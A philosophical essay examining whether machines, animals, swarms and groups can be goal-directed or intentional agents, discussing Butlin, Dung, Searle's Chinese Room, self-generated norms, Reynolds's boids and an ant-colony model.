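A system could have beliefs and still not act for reasons. O'Brien considers what else it would need, one requirement at a time. She imagines a bee that keeps trying to reach nectar behind a barrier, however much evidence it has that it cannot get through. To give up sensibly, the bee would have to revise its information rationally and have something like a desire that the evidence could suppress. But it would still have little independence if biology or a designer fixed the desire and the surroundings alone determined whether it was suppressed.

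O'Brien then imagines a computer with states like beliefs and desires. In a certain situation, it has an 80% chance of suppressing a desire its designer gave it and a 20% chance of acting on it. The designer no longer determines what happens, but it is not clear that the computer does either. Critics of the standard theory have a similar worry about people. If mental events simply cause bodily movements, they argue, the agent seems to play no part. The theory's defenders reply that these mental events are the agent's own thoughts, and that the right ones also guide the movement as it happens.

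Intentionality might also require the ability to treat something as a reason. O'Brien compares a cat that stops stalking a pigeon when a large dog appears with a child who stops reaching for an apple when her friend protests. The cat retreats out of fear. The child thinks she shouldn't take the apple because it belongs to her friend. O'Brien is inclined to count both as intentional agents and to treat the child's ability to respond to something as a reason as the mark of a special kind of intentional agent. She tentatively suggests that a first-person perspective unites them, meaning that how things feel to them helps guide what they do. Requiring such a perspective would exclude any machine without consciousness, though she admits that this condition is open to dispute.

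Patrick Butlin argued in 2023 that some machines already act for reasons. Dung quotes the central step of his argument, which a model-based learner in a maze can illustrate. The left corridor leads to food, and given the learner's goal, this fact counts in favour of turning left. The learner represents the fact and turns left because of it. According to Butlin, acting on the basis of a fact that counts in favour of the action is acting for a reason.

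Dung replies that Butlin has described only goal-directed control. When someone reaches for a cup, their motor system may compare the likely results of different arm movements and select one. The person is not aware of these calculations and cannot reflect on them. If calculating outcomes were enough for intentional action, such processes might themselves count as intentional actions.

In Dung's view, intentionality also requires that the reason belong to the system as a whole. He suggests that a system is an intentional agent if it has beliefs and can recognise its reasons as reasons, reflect on them, and endorse or reject them. He presents these abilities as sufficient and leaves open whether there are simpler ways to own a reason. He assumes that the system need not be conscious, though he admits this is controversial.

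Requiring beliefs in Starzak and Newen's sense may well be a simpler way to deal with Dung's example than requiring reflection. The information that guides the arm is not a belief by their standard, because the person cannot combine it freely with other information or use it for other purposes. Someone who knows that the cup contains hot tea, by contrast, can use this knowledge to pick it up carefully, warn a child or decide to wait.

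Whether intentional agents form a separate stage depends on what intentional agency requires. On Butlin's view, any system capable of goal-directed control is already an intentional agent. If intentional agents must be capable of reflection, or thinking about their own thoughts, they belong to Misselhorn's third level. Her second level is distinct from both goal-directed control and reflection only if intentional agency requires beliefs but not reflection.

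### States about mental states

Forms of higher-order intentionality include reflecting on one's own reasons and having beliefs about what someone else believes or wants. The two need not go together, since a system might track what its opponent knows without being able to examine its own goals.

Behaviour that seems to involve thoughts about other minds can have a simpler explanation. If a scrub jay notices a rival watching while it hides food, it later moves the food. The jay may believe that the rival knows where the food is. Or it may follow a rule to move any food it hid while a rival was in view, which requires no belief about the rival's mind. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could let a rival be present but unable to see the hiding place.

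The chess program also has to allow for another player, and it normally does so by assuming that its opponent will make the strongest reply it can find. It therefore doesn't need to represent what the opponent has noticed or overlooked. There would be more reason to ascribe higher-order intentionality to the program if it set a trap because it predicted that a particular player would miss a threat.

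### Intentions and commitment

Intending to get something takes more than wanting it and believing that one can get it. A man may want to spend Saturday at the seaside and also want to spend it at home, and believe that he can do either. If he decides on the seaside, he has an intention, and because of it he looks up trains, turns down an invitation to lunch on Saturday, and stops asking himself whether to go.

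Michael Bratman's planning theory holds that intentions cannot be reduced to beliefs and desires. An agent that intends to do something is committed to finding the means, rules out conflicting plans, and tends not to reconsider unless something important changes. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) notes that Cohen and Levesque formalized the idea by treating intention as choice with commitment.

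Programmers have built software on this model since the 1980s. In *belief-desire-intention* software, the "beliefs" are stored information about the world, the "desires" are goals, and the "intentions" are the plans that the program has adopted. A robot that delivers medicine in a hospital could run through the following cycle:

1. It updates its stored information from its sensors, for example that the north lift is out of order.
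2. It selects a goal, such as taking a package to the children's ward.
3. It searches a library for plans that serve this goal and suit the circumstances, so it passes over any plan that uses the north lift.
4. It adopts one of the remaining plans as an intention and carries out the next step.
5. It checks whether to continue with the plan, then returns to the first step.

Programmers have to decide how firmly the robot should stick to its plan. They can make it keep trying until it has delivered the package, give up only if delivery becomes impossible, or also give up if someone cancels the order. Reconsidering after every step wastes time, but a robot that never reconsiders may wait all night for a broken lift. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* also warns that a system that stops perceiving while it deliberates misses changes in its surroundings.

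The robot can use its information about the lift in many plans, and it revises the information if the lift starts working again. The state therefore has a good part of a belief's role, which merely labelling a database entry a belief would not give it. This does not show that the robot can reflect on its reasons. It can choose between two routes to the ward without considering whether it should deliver the package. *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) says that belief-desire-intention programs, and the earlier Procedural Reasoning System on which they draw, can deliberate efficiently, but it distinguishes this from reflection in a richer sense.

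A typical chess program plans but has no intentions in Bratman's sense. It may find a sequence of five moves that wins a rook, but after its opponent replies it searches again, and nothing commits it to the rest of the sequence. Intention therefore adds commitment to a plan, which goal-directed control can lack. A paper quoted in *Refinement of active inference agency ontology* also tries to mark the difference, by sorting behaviour into reactive, sentient and intentional. It requires an intention to specify its outcome fairly precisely, whereas a reinforcement learner's goals come from a reward function.

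### Whether the criteria come apart

Some living things seem to have goals but no beliefs. Bacteria reliably avoid harmful substances, which is enough for Dung to count them as goal-directed in a minimal sense. Young sunflowers follow the sun across the sky and gradually readjust if someone turns their pot. Neither behavior requires information that the organism could use for another purpose.

Even if something inside the sunflower corresponds to the position of the sun, this is not enough for thought on Dretske's theory. As Butlin (2022) explains the theory in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, an internal state must be correlated with some feature of the environment, the system must learn to respond in a certain way when it is in that state, and it must learn this partly because of the correlation. A bird that learns to eat red pellets can meet all of these conditions. A thermostat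 and the scarlet gilia, a plant whose flowers change colour at the height of summer, do not, because neither has learned its response.

The reverse case is a system that represents things but has no goals. Butlin's example is AlexNet, a neural network that sorts images into 1,000 categories. In training, it receives an image, assigns a probability to each category, and then receives the correct label, which an algorithm uses to adjust the network. It might develop a pattern of activity that correlates with pictures of pandas and, because of this correlation, causes it to answer "panda". AlexNet then meets Dretske's conditions, and it can be wrong, such as when it labels a badger as a panda. But Butlin denies that it has a goal, because its answer doesn't affect which image comes next, so it cannot give one answer in order to bring about something later.

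A reinforcement learner can. Butlin describes Q-learning, in which a program estimates the total reward that will follow from each action and corrects the estimate after each step by a fraction of

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the program has just received, Q(s, a) is its old estimate for action a in situation s, and Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the program must choose between two doors. The right-hand door gives a reward of 2 and ends the game, while the left-hand door gives nothing but leads to a room where pressing a button earns 10 and ends the game. After enough training, the estimate for the right-hand door is 2 and the estimate for the left-hand door is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. The program goes left because doing so lets it earn the 10 later. Butlin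 calls such behaviour instrumental and considers it enough for having a goal, even though a model-free learner does not represent the button when it chooses the door.

AlexNet separates the criteria only on some theories of representation. It represents pandas without pursuing anything according to Dretske's theory, but according to success semantics it represents nothing, because its "panda" pattern never combines with a goal. The bacterium is a better example because it has a goal in the minimal sense and no beliefs on either theory. Goals without beliefs are therefore easier to establish than representations without goals.

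### Lever presses as evidence of belief

This separation becomes doubtful if "goal-directed" means goal-directed control. In 1990, Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued that an animal's action should be explained by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that it depends on a belief that the action causes access to some outcome and a desire for that outcome. If Heyes and Dickinson are right, the contingency and devaluation tests for goal-directed control are also tests for belief and desire, and a rat that passes both is already a simple intentional agent.

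Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that no experiment can test a belief in isolation. If a rat fails a test, its other beliefs or desires may be the reason. They also thought the tests neglected animals' evolutionary history and natural surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, replied that they never claimed one experiment could settle the matter. But people readily explain even a sunflower's movements by beliefs and desires, so scientists must be able to say when such an explanation is unacceptable.

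One of their disagreements concerns omission schedules, in which an animal gets food only if it refrains from a particular action. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, chicks could reach a food bowl only by walking away from it, but they kept running towards it. Allen and Bekoff suggested that the chicks might still believe that approaching the bowl worked, because they reached food about 30% of the time.

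Heyes and Dickinson answer with data from a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual signal for food. Under a new schedule, pecking cancelled the food. The pigeon eventually stopped pecking, the food came back, and the pigeon started pecking again. This cycle occurred twice in 40 trials. A false belief that pecking produced food would not explain the pattern, because the pigeon resumed pecking after it had received food for *not* pecking.

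Allen and Bekoff also argued that a state can be about something without leading to action through practical reasoning. For example, a bee might have a map of its surroundings even if it fails every test of such reasoning. Heyes and Dickinson ask how anyone could tell that the map was about the surroundings for the bee, and not just for the scientist, unless the bee used it to act rationally. Success in its natural habitat would not show that the bee acts rationally, since evolution can make unthinking behaviour look rational there. Heyes and Dickinson's objection is a good reason to test animals and machines in unfamiliar conditions, but it shows only that some representations are hard to detect, not that they don't exist.

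Passing the tests may also show less than Heyes and Dickinson suppose. In *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, Butterfill argues that no single model fits every purposive action, so an action can be purposive without being explained the way we explain a person's deliberate choice. A rat that presses a lever because it wants food and expects pressing to bring it may be unable to use this information for anything except pressing. By Starzak and Newen's standard, the rat would have something closer to a belief if it also went to wait by the food tray when another rat pressed the lever.

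## Whether goals and meanings given by designers count

A rat that presses a lever for food is hungry, and nobody decided that it should want food. A planning program in a maze might pass the same tests as the rat, but only because a programmer decided that food was worth 1 and an empty corridor 0. This suggests that the program's goal is really the programmer's. One can make a similar complaint about meaning, because a number in the program's memory may stand for the left corridor only because someone decided that it should. The objection threatens both criteria at once:

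1. The goals of an artificial system, and the meanings of its states, come from the people who design, train or use it.
2. If a goal or meaning comes from someone else, the system does not have it in its own right.
3. A goal-directed agent must have goals in its own right, and an intentional agent must also have states with meaning in their own right.
4. No artificial system is therefore an agent of either kind.

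Misselhorn's point that programmers cannot predict a chess program's moves does not answer this objection, because they still chose its objective.

### Searle and the Chinese Room

The word "eggs" on a shopping list is about eggs only because people use it that way, so its intentionality is derived. The shopper's thought about eggs has original intentionality, since it doesn't need a reader to give it meaning. SIUE's *Searle*, a set of university teaching notes, applies the distinction to a simple chess computer, whose intentionality is at most derived from that of its programmers.

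In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) says that we find it natural to describe tools as if they had minds because they are extensions of our purposes. This is why people say that an automatic door "knows" when to open. He thinks such talk is harmless as long as nobody takes it literally.

Some researchers meant it literally when they said that computers understood stories. Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank that could answer questions about events in a restaurant. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, the program could work out that he didn't eat it, although that isn't in the story.

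In reply, Searle imagines himself alone in a locked room with a rulebook in English and piles of Chinese writing, which he cannot read. People outside pass in more Chinese writing. He compares the shapes with those in the rulebook and passes back the shapes it prescribes. Without his knowing it, the papers he receives contain stories and questions, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that running a program, even the right one, is never enough for understanding.

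According to the systems reply, Searle is only one part of a system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system, including the rulebook and his notes, understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, outside the room. He would then contain the whole system, but he still wouldn't know which word meant "hamburger". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, he also objects that the reply would imply that minds are everywhere, since one can describe even a stomach as processing information.

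The virtual mind reply, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* sets out, is harder to answer. If someone asks in Chinese, "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers will not describe Searle. If anyone understands the questions, it is a distinct mind that the running program has created, and Searle's ignorance of Chinese does not rule out such a mind. But the answers are not evidence enough that one exists, because a character in a novel can also differ from the author in these ways without understanding anything.

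Supporters of the robot reply concede that a computer shut in a room understands nothing. They propose giving it cameras and arms, so that it can learn what hamburgers are by seeing and handling them. Even if the cameras only send more symbols into the room, as one could object, these symbols would have reliable causal connections with hamburgers. On theories such as Dretske's, such connections help to make a state about something. It may not matter that the man in the room is unaware of them, since a single nerve cell is also unaware of what it helps a person see.

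Even if Searle is right, his argument covers only what a program provides by itself, and he accepts that a machine with the causal powers of a brain could think. His argument is also only about understanding a language. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out, a robot might have the beliefs and desires of a dog without understanding any language.

The objection's first premise is plausible for a machine's words, which depend on human linguistic practices for their meaning, as Misselhorn says of ChatGPT's sentence about apples. It is less plausible for states inside a trained network. For example, nobody assigned meanings to the states of the box-pushing network, and researchers had to experiment to find out which ones represented its plan.

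Longin (2020), in *Towards a Middle-Ground Theory of Agency for Artificial Intelligence*, denies that any current system has intentionality that emerges from the system itself. He says that human developers put the representations into simpler things, such as maps and basic robots, but that machine-learning systems develop their own internal representations. Their developers supply a learning procedure and something to learn from, but need not decide what any particular state will represent. Whether a state represents anything still depends on one's theory of representation.

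### Norms that a system generates itself

It is harder to say what would make a goal a system's own. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, give one of the most detailed answers. They set three conditions for even minimal agency:

- **Individuality:** the system must distinguish itself from its surroundings. A cell does this by producing its own membrane, whereas a gas in a bottle has a boundary only because of the bottle.
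- **Interactional asymmetry:** the system must at least sometimes be the one that changes how it and its environment affect each other.
- **Normativity:** it must make these changes in line with a goal or norm that arises from its own organisation.

A kitten warmed by its mother fails the second condition because the mother brings about the warming, even though it is good for the kitten. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their tremors, but the tremors fail the third condition because they don't follow any norm of the person's. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three conditions.

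The second condition does not require the agent to supply most of the energy. A gliding bird lets the wind carry it and steers with slight movements of its wings. Barandiaran and colleagues express the idea with three equations:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p belongs to Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions under which they interact. The first two equations are symmetrical, since the system and the environment each change at a rate that depends on both states. The third adds that the system's state changes some of the conditions, p, during some period T. Someone who dives off a cliff falls much as someone who slips does, because gravity and the air dominate both falls. But the diver's muscles caused the change from standing on rock to falling through air.

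The third condition is the most important for machines. A bacterium that swims into poison has failed at something, whereas a planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity. The bacterium's membrane holds together the chemicals whose reactions build the membrane, and this network breaks down without food. The bacterium therefore ought to do something for its own sake, whether or not anyone observes it.

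Barandiaran and colleagues conclude that a system that merely optimises an externally fixed function is not a model of agency. The program in the maze is such a system, since someone else defined its reward and nothing in it breaks down if it never finds the food. They also doubt that typical robots meet the first condition, because a robot may count as one thing only because someone joined its parts and finds the result useful. Tomczyk (2024) similarly notes in *I Act Therefore I Live?* that the designer of an artificial system always determines its boundaries.

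Longin adopts the three conditions but thinks that AI systems meet them all. He says they meet the third "trivially", because people program them to fulfil some goal, such as minimising error or maximising reward. But he explains the condition as requiring norms that the system itself generates. A program that someone wrote to maximise reward follows a norm it did not generate, so Longin has shown only that AI systems meet a weaker condition.

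The stricter condition still allows some norms to come partly from outside. Barandiaran and colleagues accept this for social norms, for example, provided that the individual internalises them and that success or failure has some effect on the individual. Where a norm began therefore matters less than whether meeting it or failing to meet it affects the system.

A robotic vacuum cleaner that returns to its dock when its battery is low may have something at stake, because it needs charge to move and must reach the dock to recharge. Taken literally, the definition might make it an agent when it recharges, though not when it cleans the floor. Barandiaran and colleagues would probably object that a fixed rule in one component sends it back, whereas they require the system as a whole to regulate its behaviour. But they leave open how to treat animal reflexes, which can also work independently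 of the rest of the body.

They do not rule out artificial agents. They count a living system that regulates its interactions as an agent, but they do not require an agent to be alive or have a metabolism. A robot might instead acquire norms from the need to maintain its own habits. Barandiaran and Rama compare a habit to a riverbed, which guides the water that carves it deeper. A single habit does not amount to a subject, but if many habits depend on one another, an action can be good or bad for all of them together. Tomczyk suggests that a genuinely autonomous artificial system would be functionally indistinguishable from a living organism, though not biologically alive.

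### Human goals behind the machine's goals

Popa, in *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, accepts that AI systems can be agents in a minimal sense but denies that their goals belong to them. She imagines a program that monitors its user's mental health. It may learn to recognise warning signs that nobody listed for it and respond by suggesting a helpline, but it does so to serve its designers' goal of getting people help. Popa holds that any goal an AI system sets itself is likewise a sub-goal of a human one. Even if scientists created artificial organisms that could reproduce, she would explain the offspring by the aims of the research project.

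*Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) argues that solving problems requires the ability to find and initiate sub-goals, and that this makes artificial agents a distinctive source of risk. A user can choose the result without considering every step the system will take to reach it.

Popa's argument is weaker as a claim about ownership. A taxi driver who heads for the airport is pursuing a sub-goal of his passenger's, but reaching the airport is also his own goal. Popa could reasonably answer that the driver has a further goal of his own, such as earning a living, while the monitoring program has none. But then the program is disqualified because it lacks a further goal of its own, rather than because its goal serves someone else's. The question is again whether the program's highest goal can be its own if someone else gave it that goal.

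Popa's main concern is responsibility. Some philosophers worry that nobody will be responsible when a machine learns to do something its makers could not foresee. She replies that we can still ask what people built the machine to do and whether its design suited that purpose. But responsibility does not depend on whose goal it was. A guard dog's owner may be responsible for a bite even though it was the dog that wanted to bite.

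Popa also rejects the third premise, at least for minimal agency, since she counts a system as an agent even though its goals belong to people. Misselhorn similarly accepts functional agents whose states have only derived intentionality.

Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current AI systems have even basic agency. In their view, an agent pursues its own aims and keeps adapting to its surroundings, as a bacterium does when it adjusts its movements to survive. They argue that AI systems optimise outcomes that people specified in advance, so the systems' goal-directedness is more apparent than real. They add that language models respond mechanically to prompts and cannot learn from experience in real time.

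The complaint about learning does not concern designers, and it does not apply to every system. A reinforcement learner can keep correcting its estimates while in use, and a language-model agent that tries a different repair after a failed test is adapting, at least within that task. The complaint about objectives does apply to these systems, but the bacterium is a poor contrast because it did not choose survival as its aim either and cannot exchange it for another.

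Formosa and colleagues also compare AI systems to people who grew up under severe oppression, because training imposes values on the systems that they cannot examine and revise. They use the comparison to argue that the systems lack full autonomy, and it is a good reason to think so, but it is not a reason to deny that the systems have goals. A woman who was raised to always obey her husband may not be fully autonomous, but she still acts for a reason when she cooks the meal he asked for. Formosa and colleagues leave open whether a future artificial system could have basic agency, even without consciousness.

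### Evolution and other origins

Dung argues that an account of agency should be to some extent origin-neutral, meaning that it should not require agents to have a particular origin. Evolution produced human agents, but an account that required evolution would exclude artificial agents, and groups such as companies, before anyone had examined them. His reason is partly practical, since an account that excludes every machine can't describe how machines differ in the abilities that matter for agency. He allows that further investigation might show that only certain origins produce agents.

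Evolution provides a more direct argument against the second premise. Nobody chooses to feel hungry or to fear falling. People inherit these motives, which helped their ancestors survive, yet a hungry woman's desire for lunch is her own. A goal can therefore belong to an agent that did not choose it.

Popa would point out that natural selection only looks like a designer, whereas a machine has real designers with goals of their own. The program's goal already belongs to someone else, unlike the hungry woman's desire for lunch, which is hers alone.

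Selective breeding is a problem for this reply. Farmers bred sheepdogs to herd because they wanted help with their sheep. A young sheepdog that rounds up the children in a garden is doing what it wants to do, even if no farmer wants the children rounded up. One might answer that the urge is the dog's own because the dog enjoys herding or becomes restless without it. That may be right, but then the farmers' intentions do not make the urge any less its own.

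Supporters of self-generated norms should agree that a system's origin is not decisive. Barandiaran and Rama deliberately base norms on how a system maintains itself now, not on its evolutionary history. If a laboratory built an exact copy of a bacterium to clean up oil, the copy would need food as much as the original does and could fail to find it in the same way, so on their approach both would have norms of their own. Barandiaran and Rama disagree with Dung about what a system must be like to have goals, but they agree that a designer's involvement does not by itself rule goals out.

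### Goals that nobody intended

The first premise faces a further difficulty when a system pursues something its designers did not want. Suppose engineers train a planning learner to find food in mazes where the food always happens to be under a lamp. They then put the food and the lamp in different corners. The learner goes to the lamp and stays there. When they move the lamp, it plans a new route to it, passing the food on the way. These trials suggest that the learner has acquired the goal of reaching the lamp, although only experiments can show whether a real system has done so.

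Nobody gave the learner this goal in the ordinary sense. By choosing those mazes, the engineers gave it at most indirectly, in a sense so broad that a teacher would also give her pupils every mistaken idea they pick up in her lessons.

The case also counts against Popa's claim that a system's own goals are always sub-goals of human ones. Going to the lamp no longer serves the goal of finding food and may even prevent the learner from reaching the food. Popa discusses a similar failure, in which a toy robot learns to race around a flat and injures a child. She says the designers should have allowed for safety as well as entertainment. She could also say that the engineers should have varied the position of the food. That answer would help settle who should correct the learner, but knowing the engineers' goal would not help anyone predict where the learner will go next.

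However, a goal does not become a system's own just because nobody intended it. If a programmer mistypes 19 as 91, a thermostat will heat a room toward 91 degrees. Nobody intended that goal, but it is no more the thermostat's own than 19 would have been.

The lamp-seeking learner differs from the thermostat because it learned its goal. Dung holds that a highly autonomous system must be able to develop goals that its designer did not intentionally give it, as a cat does when it acquires new preferences. The learner has some of this ability, unlike the thermostat.

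But suppose the engineers train a second learner with food in many different places, and it comes to pursue food, as they hoped. It has the same program as the first learner, and it acquired its goal and uses it to choose a route in the same way. It would be strange if the first learner owned its goal only because the engineers' plan had failed, so either both learners own their goals or neither does.

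Barandiaran and colleagues would say neither learner owns its goal, because neither has anything to lose if it fails. Formosa and colleagues would not call either learner fully autonomous, because neither can consider whether lamps or food are worth pursuing.

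## Simple units and the complex systems they form

A whole can have a goal that its parts lack. In a heating system, neither the sensor nor the boiler can keep a room at 19 degrees by itself, but together they do, and an engineer connected them for that purpose. It is harder to judge whether a whole has a goal when many similar units each follow a few simple rules without central control, and together do something that none of the rules specifies. If such a whole can be goal-directed or intentional when its units are not, a swarm of robots might belong at a higher level of Misselhorn's ladder than any robot in it.

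### Reynolds's flock

Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock of birds without scripting the path of each one. He called his simulated birds "boids" and gave them three rules, in order of priority:

1. **Collision avoidance:** avoid hitting nearby flockmates.
2. **Velocity matching:** try to fly in the same direction and at the same speed as nearby flockmates.
3. **Flock centring:** try to stay close to nearby flockmates, by steering towards the middle of them.

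Each rule produces an acceleration in some direction. Reynolds first averaged these accelerations, but when a boid was heading for a wall, one rule could turn it left and another right, so that it flew almost straight on. In the later version, a boid adds the accelerations in order of priority until it reaches its maximum acceleration. In an emergency, it may not steer towards the centre of the flock at all.

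The fact that each boid responds only to nearby boids matters as much as the rules it follows. In an early version, every boid steered towards the centre of the whole flock, and widely scattered boids all converged on it at once. When Reynolds limited each boid to its own neighbourhood, the flock could split around an obstacle, because a boid with close neighbours is unaffected when the rest of the flock turns away.

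The flock shows plasticity, because boids that Reynolds started at random positions, headings and speeds soon flew together in roughly the same direction. It also shows some persistence. After an obstacle divides the flock, the two halves can rejoin unless they drift so far apart that no boid reacts to the other half.

A single boid also passes the tests of persistence and plasticity. It settles at a certain distance from its neighbours wherever it starts, and it returns to that distance if something pushes it away. The flock therefore ranks no higher on these tests than its units, or than the marble in its bowl. Reynolds describes the flock as a "relaxation solution" to the constraints the rules impose, since the boids eventually balance crowding together against keeping apart. Unlike the marble, a boid responds to information about its surroundings, as a thermostat does, but it uses this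 information only to correct its own course. Nothing in the program measures or corrects the shape of the flock.

Neither the boid nor the flock represents a goal. A boid computes its next movement from its neighbours' positions and velocities, without comparing possible outcomes. Reynolds calls velocity matching a predictive version of collision avoidance, because boids with similar velocities are unlikely to collide soon. Reynolds made that prediction when he wrote the rule, and the boid follows the rule by copying its neighbours' velocities, without predicting anything itself.

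What Reynolds calls "happy aimless flocking" is of limited use in a film, where the birds may have to cross the screen on cue, so he added an urge to fly towards a target. A script passes the target to the flock, and each boid stores it in its own "migratory goal register". The flock now has a destination in the way a thermostat has a set temperature, but only because every boid has that destination, and a boid flying alone would get there too.

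Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, imagines a flock in which each bird moves towards any food it detects and also keeps within a certain distance of its neighbours. If a few birds detect food and the others keep up with them, the flock will reach food that most of its members never detected. The flock is searching for food, although many of its members are only following other birds at any given moment.

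### Ants that build with pine needles

Ants can coordinate without meeting, because what one ant leaves behind affects what the next one does. Biologists call this stigmergy. *From simple rules to quasi intentionality* (Sarosiek, 2025) reports that captive colonies of the ant *Camponotus barbaricus* build barriers of pine needles even when nothing threatens them. If part of a barrier is missing, the colonies often start by rebuilding the sections that had been stable before, even when different workers do it. Each worker responds only to the needles, the space and the traces around it, without a plan of the barrier.

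Sarosiek wrote a computer model of this behaviour. It has a grid of 30 by 30 cells with a nest in the middle and starts with ten workers, each of which can detect things up to three cells away. They follow three sets of rules:

- **Foraging:** a worker wanders about, usually picks up any food it detects, and follows a scent trail back to the nest.
- **Collecting:** a worker that comes across a needle picks it up with probability 0.3e^(−0.1*d*), where *d* is the distance to the nearest nest entrance.
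- **Building:** a worker carrying a needle drops it with probability 0.1 + 0.4(ρ/ρ_max)², where ρ is the number of needles in the eight surrounding cells and ρ_max is the highest such number in the run so far.

The chance of picking up a needle is 30% at the entrance and about 11% ten cells away. The chance of dropping one rises from 10% where there are no other needles to 50% where they are densest, so piles tend to grow. Whenever a cell has kept at least one needle for ten steps in a row, the model multiplies the cell's attractiveness to workers by 1.2. The cell becomes less attractive if the needles disappear. A cell's attractiveness therefore reflects whether needles have lasted there, although no worker remembers this. Every 500 steps, a disturbance halves the structure everywhere.

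Sarosiek calls a system "quasi-intentional" if it is organised as if for a purpose but has no central representation or conscious intention. The three signs she looks for are that the system prepares for disturbances, adjusts its behaviour over time, and retains patterns that have worked. Unlike Misselhorn's quasi-beliefs, quasi-intentionality in this sense does not require states that function as beliefs.

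The evidence for preparation is weak. Over 300 runs, building events averaged 0.492 per step in the period before a disturbance, below the threshold Sarosiek had set for a strong effect. The workers also have no information about coming disturbances, so they cannot be building in anticipation of one. Running the model without disturbances would show whether they build just as much.

The evidence for adjustment seems stronger in the rise of average stability, which grew about ninefold, from 790 in early cycles to 7,086 in late ones, though much of this increase may reflect only the passing of time. Stability in the model is the number of steps for which a cell has kept at least one needle. It therefore rises with every step until the cell is empty, and halving a pile does not necessarily empty the cell.

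Retention, measured as the overlap between the structure before and after a disturbance, averaged 0.80. But a disturbance that halves everything leaves the old pattern in place, only fainter. A more informative test would be to clear whole sections and see whether the workers restored them. Sarosiek suggests removing the attractiveness values to test whether the rebuilding depends on them.

She also points out that a thermostat returns a room to a fixed setting, whereas the barrier returns to a pattern that has survived earlier disturbances. The difference is real, but a footpath across a lawn does the same as the barrier. People walk where the grass is already worn, so if a gardener reseeds part of the path, it soon reappears. The path depends on its history, but it is not about anything and cannot be mistaken. Similarly, nothing in the ant model would count as the colony wrongly expecting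 an attack.

The model therefore does not support the word "intentional", or even "quasi-intentional". At most, it shows behavioural goal-directedness with a memory stored in the surroundings. Sarosiek has not fitted the model to data from real ants, and she leaves open whether quasi-intentionality is a separate category or just a more detailed description of self-organisation.

### Taking part in a collective action

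Most ants work with other ants, but a machine may also work with a person. Suppose a woman and a robot carry a table through a doorway. Many philosophers hold that only intentional agents can take part in a collective action, which would make the robot no more than a tool. Strasser, in *Can Artificial Systems Be Part of a Collective Action?*, argues against this in the 2015 collection that Misselhorn edited. Her argument is roughly as follows:

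1. Taking part in a collective action requires interacting successfully with the other participants.
2. This requires anticipating what they will do and coordinating with them.
3. A system may be able to do both without being an intentional agent, and without higher-order abilities such as a theory of mind, the ability to ascribe mental states to others.
4. Goal-directedness, together with certain social and cognitive abilities, may therefore be enough for taking part.

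The robot might qualify if it is trying to get the table into the next room, predicts from the woman's movements that she is about to turn, and turns with her. A trolley that rolls wherever she pushes it would not qualify.

The third premise has some support. Strasser and Wilby argue in *The AI-Stance* that infants and animals can act jointly with others without the rich network of beliefs that Davidson required. But a machine, unlike a child, may be excellent at finding means to an end yet unable to choose or reconsider the end. The robot might find a better route than the woman could, but it cannot consider whether the table should stay where it is.

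On Bratman's view, people cooperate only if each of them intends the end, so someone who helps to make a sauce at gunpoint is not cooperating. Strasser and Wilby respond to this requirement by allowing asymmetric joint actions, in which one partner has only minimal agency. Strasser (2024) calls these cases "quasi-social" to distinguish them from full joint action.

Strasser's conditions may be more demanding than they seem. If the robot predicts the woman's next step and chooses its own step based on where the table will end up, it has goal-directed control. To deny that it is an intentional agent, Strasser must then reject Butlin's view that such control is enough for acting for a reason. A boid falls well short of her conditions because it neither anticipates its neighbours' movements nor shares an aim with them.

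It is also unclear how far the argument extends to groups that contain only machines. The woman intends to move the table, and the carrying may count as an action only because of her intention. If two robots carried the table, neither would contribute such an intention. Strasser and Wilby limit their proposal to interactions between people and machines and leave other cases to future research.

### When the group is itself an agent

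When a woman and a robot carry a table together, they do not form a third agent. List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, makes the same point about striking workers. They act together, but the agents are still the individual workers. A company, by contrast, may be an agent in its own right.

Stapleton and Froese (2015), in *Is Collective Agency a Coherent Idea?*, argue that a collective agent must be an agent itself and that its members must be agents too. At each level they apply the three conditions for minimal agency proposed by Barandiaran and colleagues, which are individuality, asymmetry and norms of the agent's own. The table-carrying robot does not meet these conditions because its goals do not arise from any need of its own. Stapleton and Froese thought nobody had yet built a robot team that met the conditions as a whole. Such a team would be an agent, but not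 a collective one, because the individual robots would still not be agents.

Stapleton and Froese therefore accept that a whole can be an agent when its parts are not. They disagree with Strasser mainly about whether a machine with goals and social skills is any kind of agent.

They also apply the conditions to Reynolds's flock. It may count as an individual, because its members' behaviour holds it together whether or not anyone is watching. It probably also meets the asymmetry condition, since it moves itself and is not just blown about. But they argue that it has no norms of its own, because it cannot regulate how well it is doing. The flock exists if and only if the boids follow the three rules.

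This argument seems too hasty, because a flock can be more or less scattered and can recover without any change in its rules, since flock centring acts most strongly on boids at its edge. A better reason to deny that the flock has norms is that nothing depends on its recovery, since a boid that loses the flock flies just as well alone.

An ant colony is a stronger candidate for agency. Its members do different jobs and cannot survive alone, chemical markers show which ants belong to it, and workers die defending it. The colony also keeps its food supply and temperature within the limits it needs to survive. Yet it is less unified than an animal's body, because it can move to a new site only if each ant goes there. By contrast, Stapleton and Froese think the cells of a body may not be agents, because the body controls them so tightly and can even make them destroy themselves.

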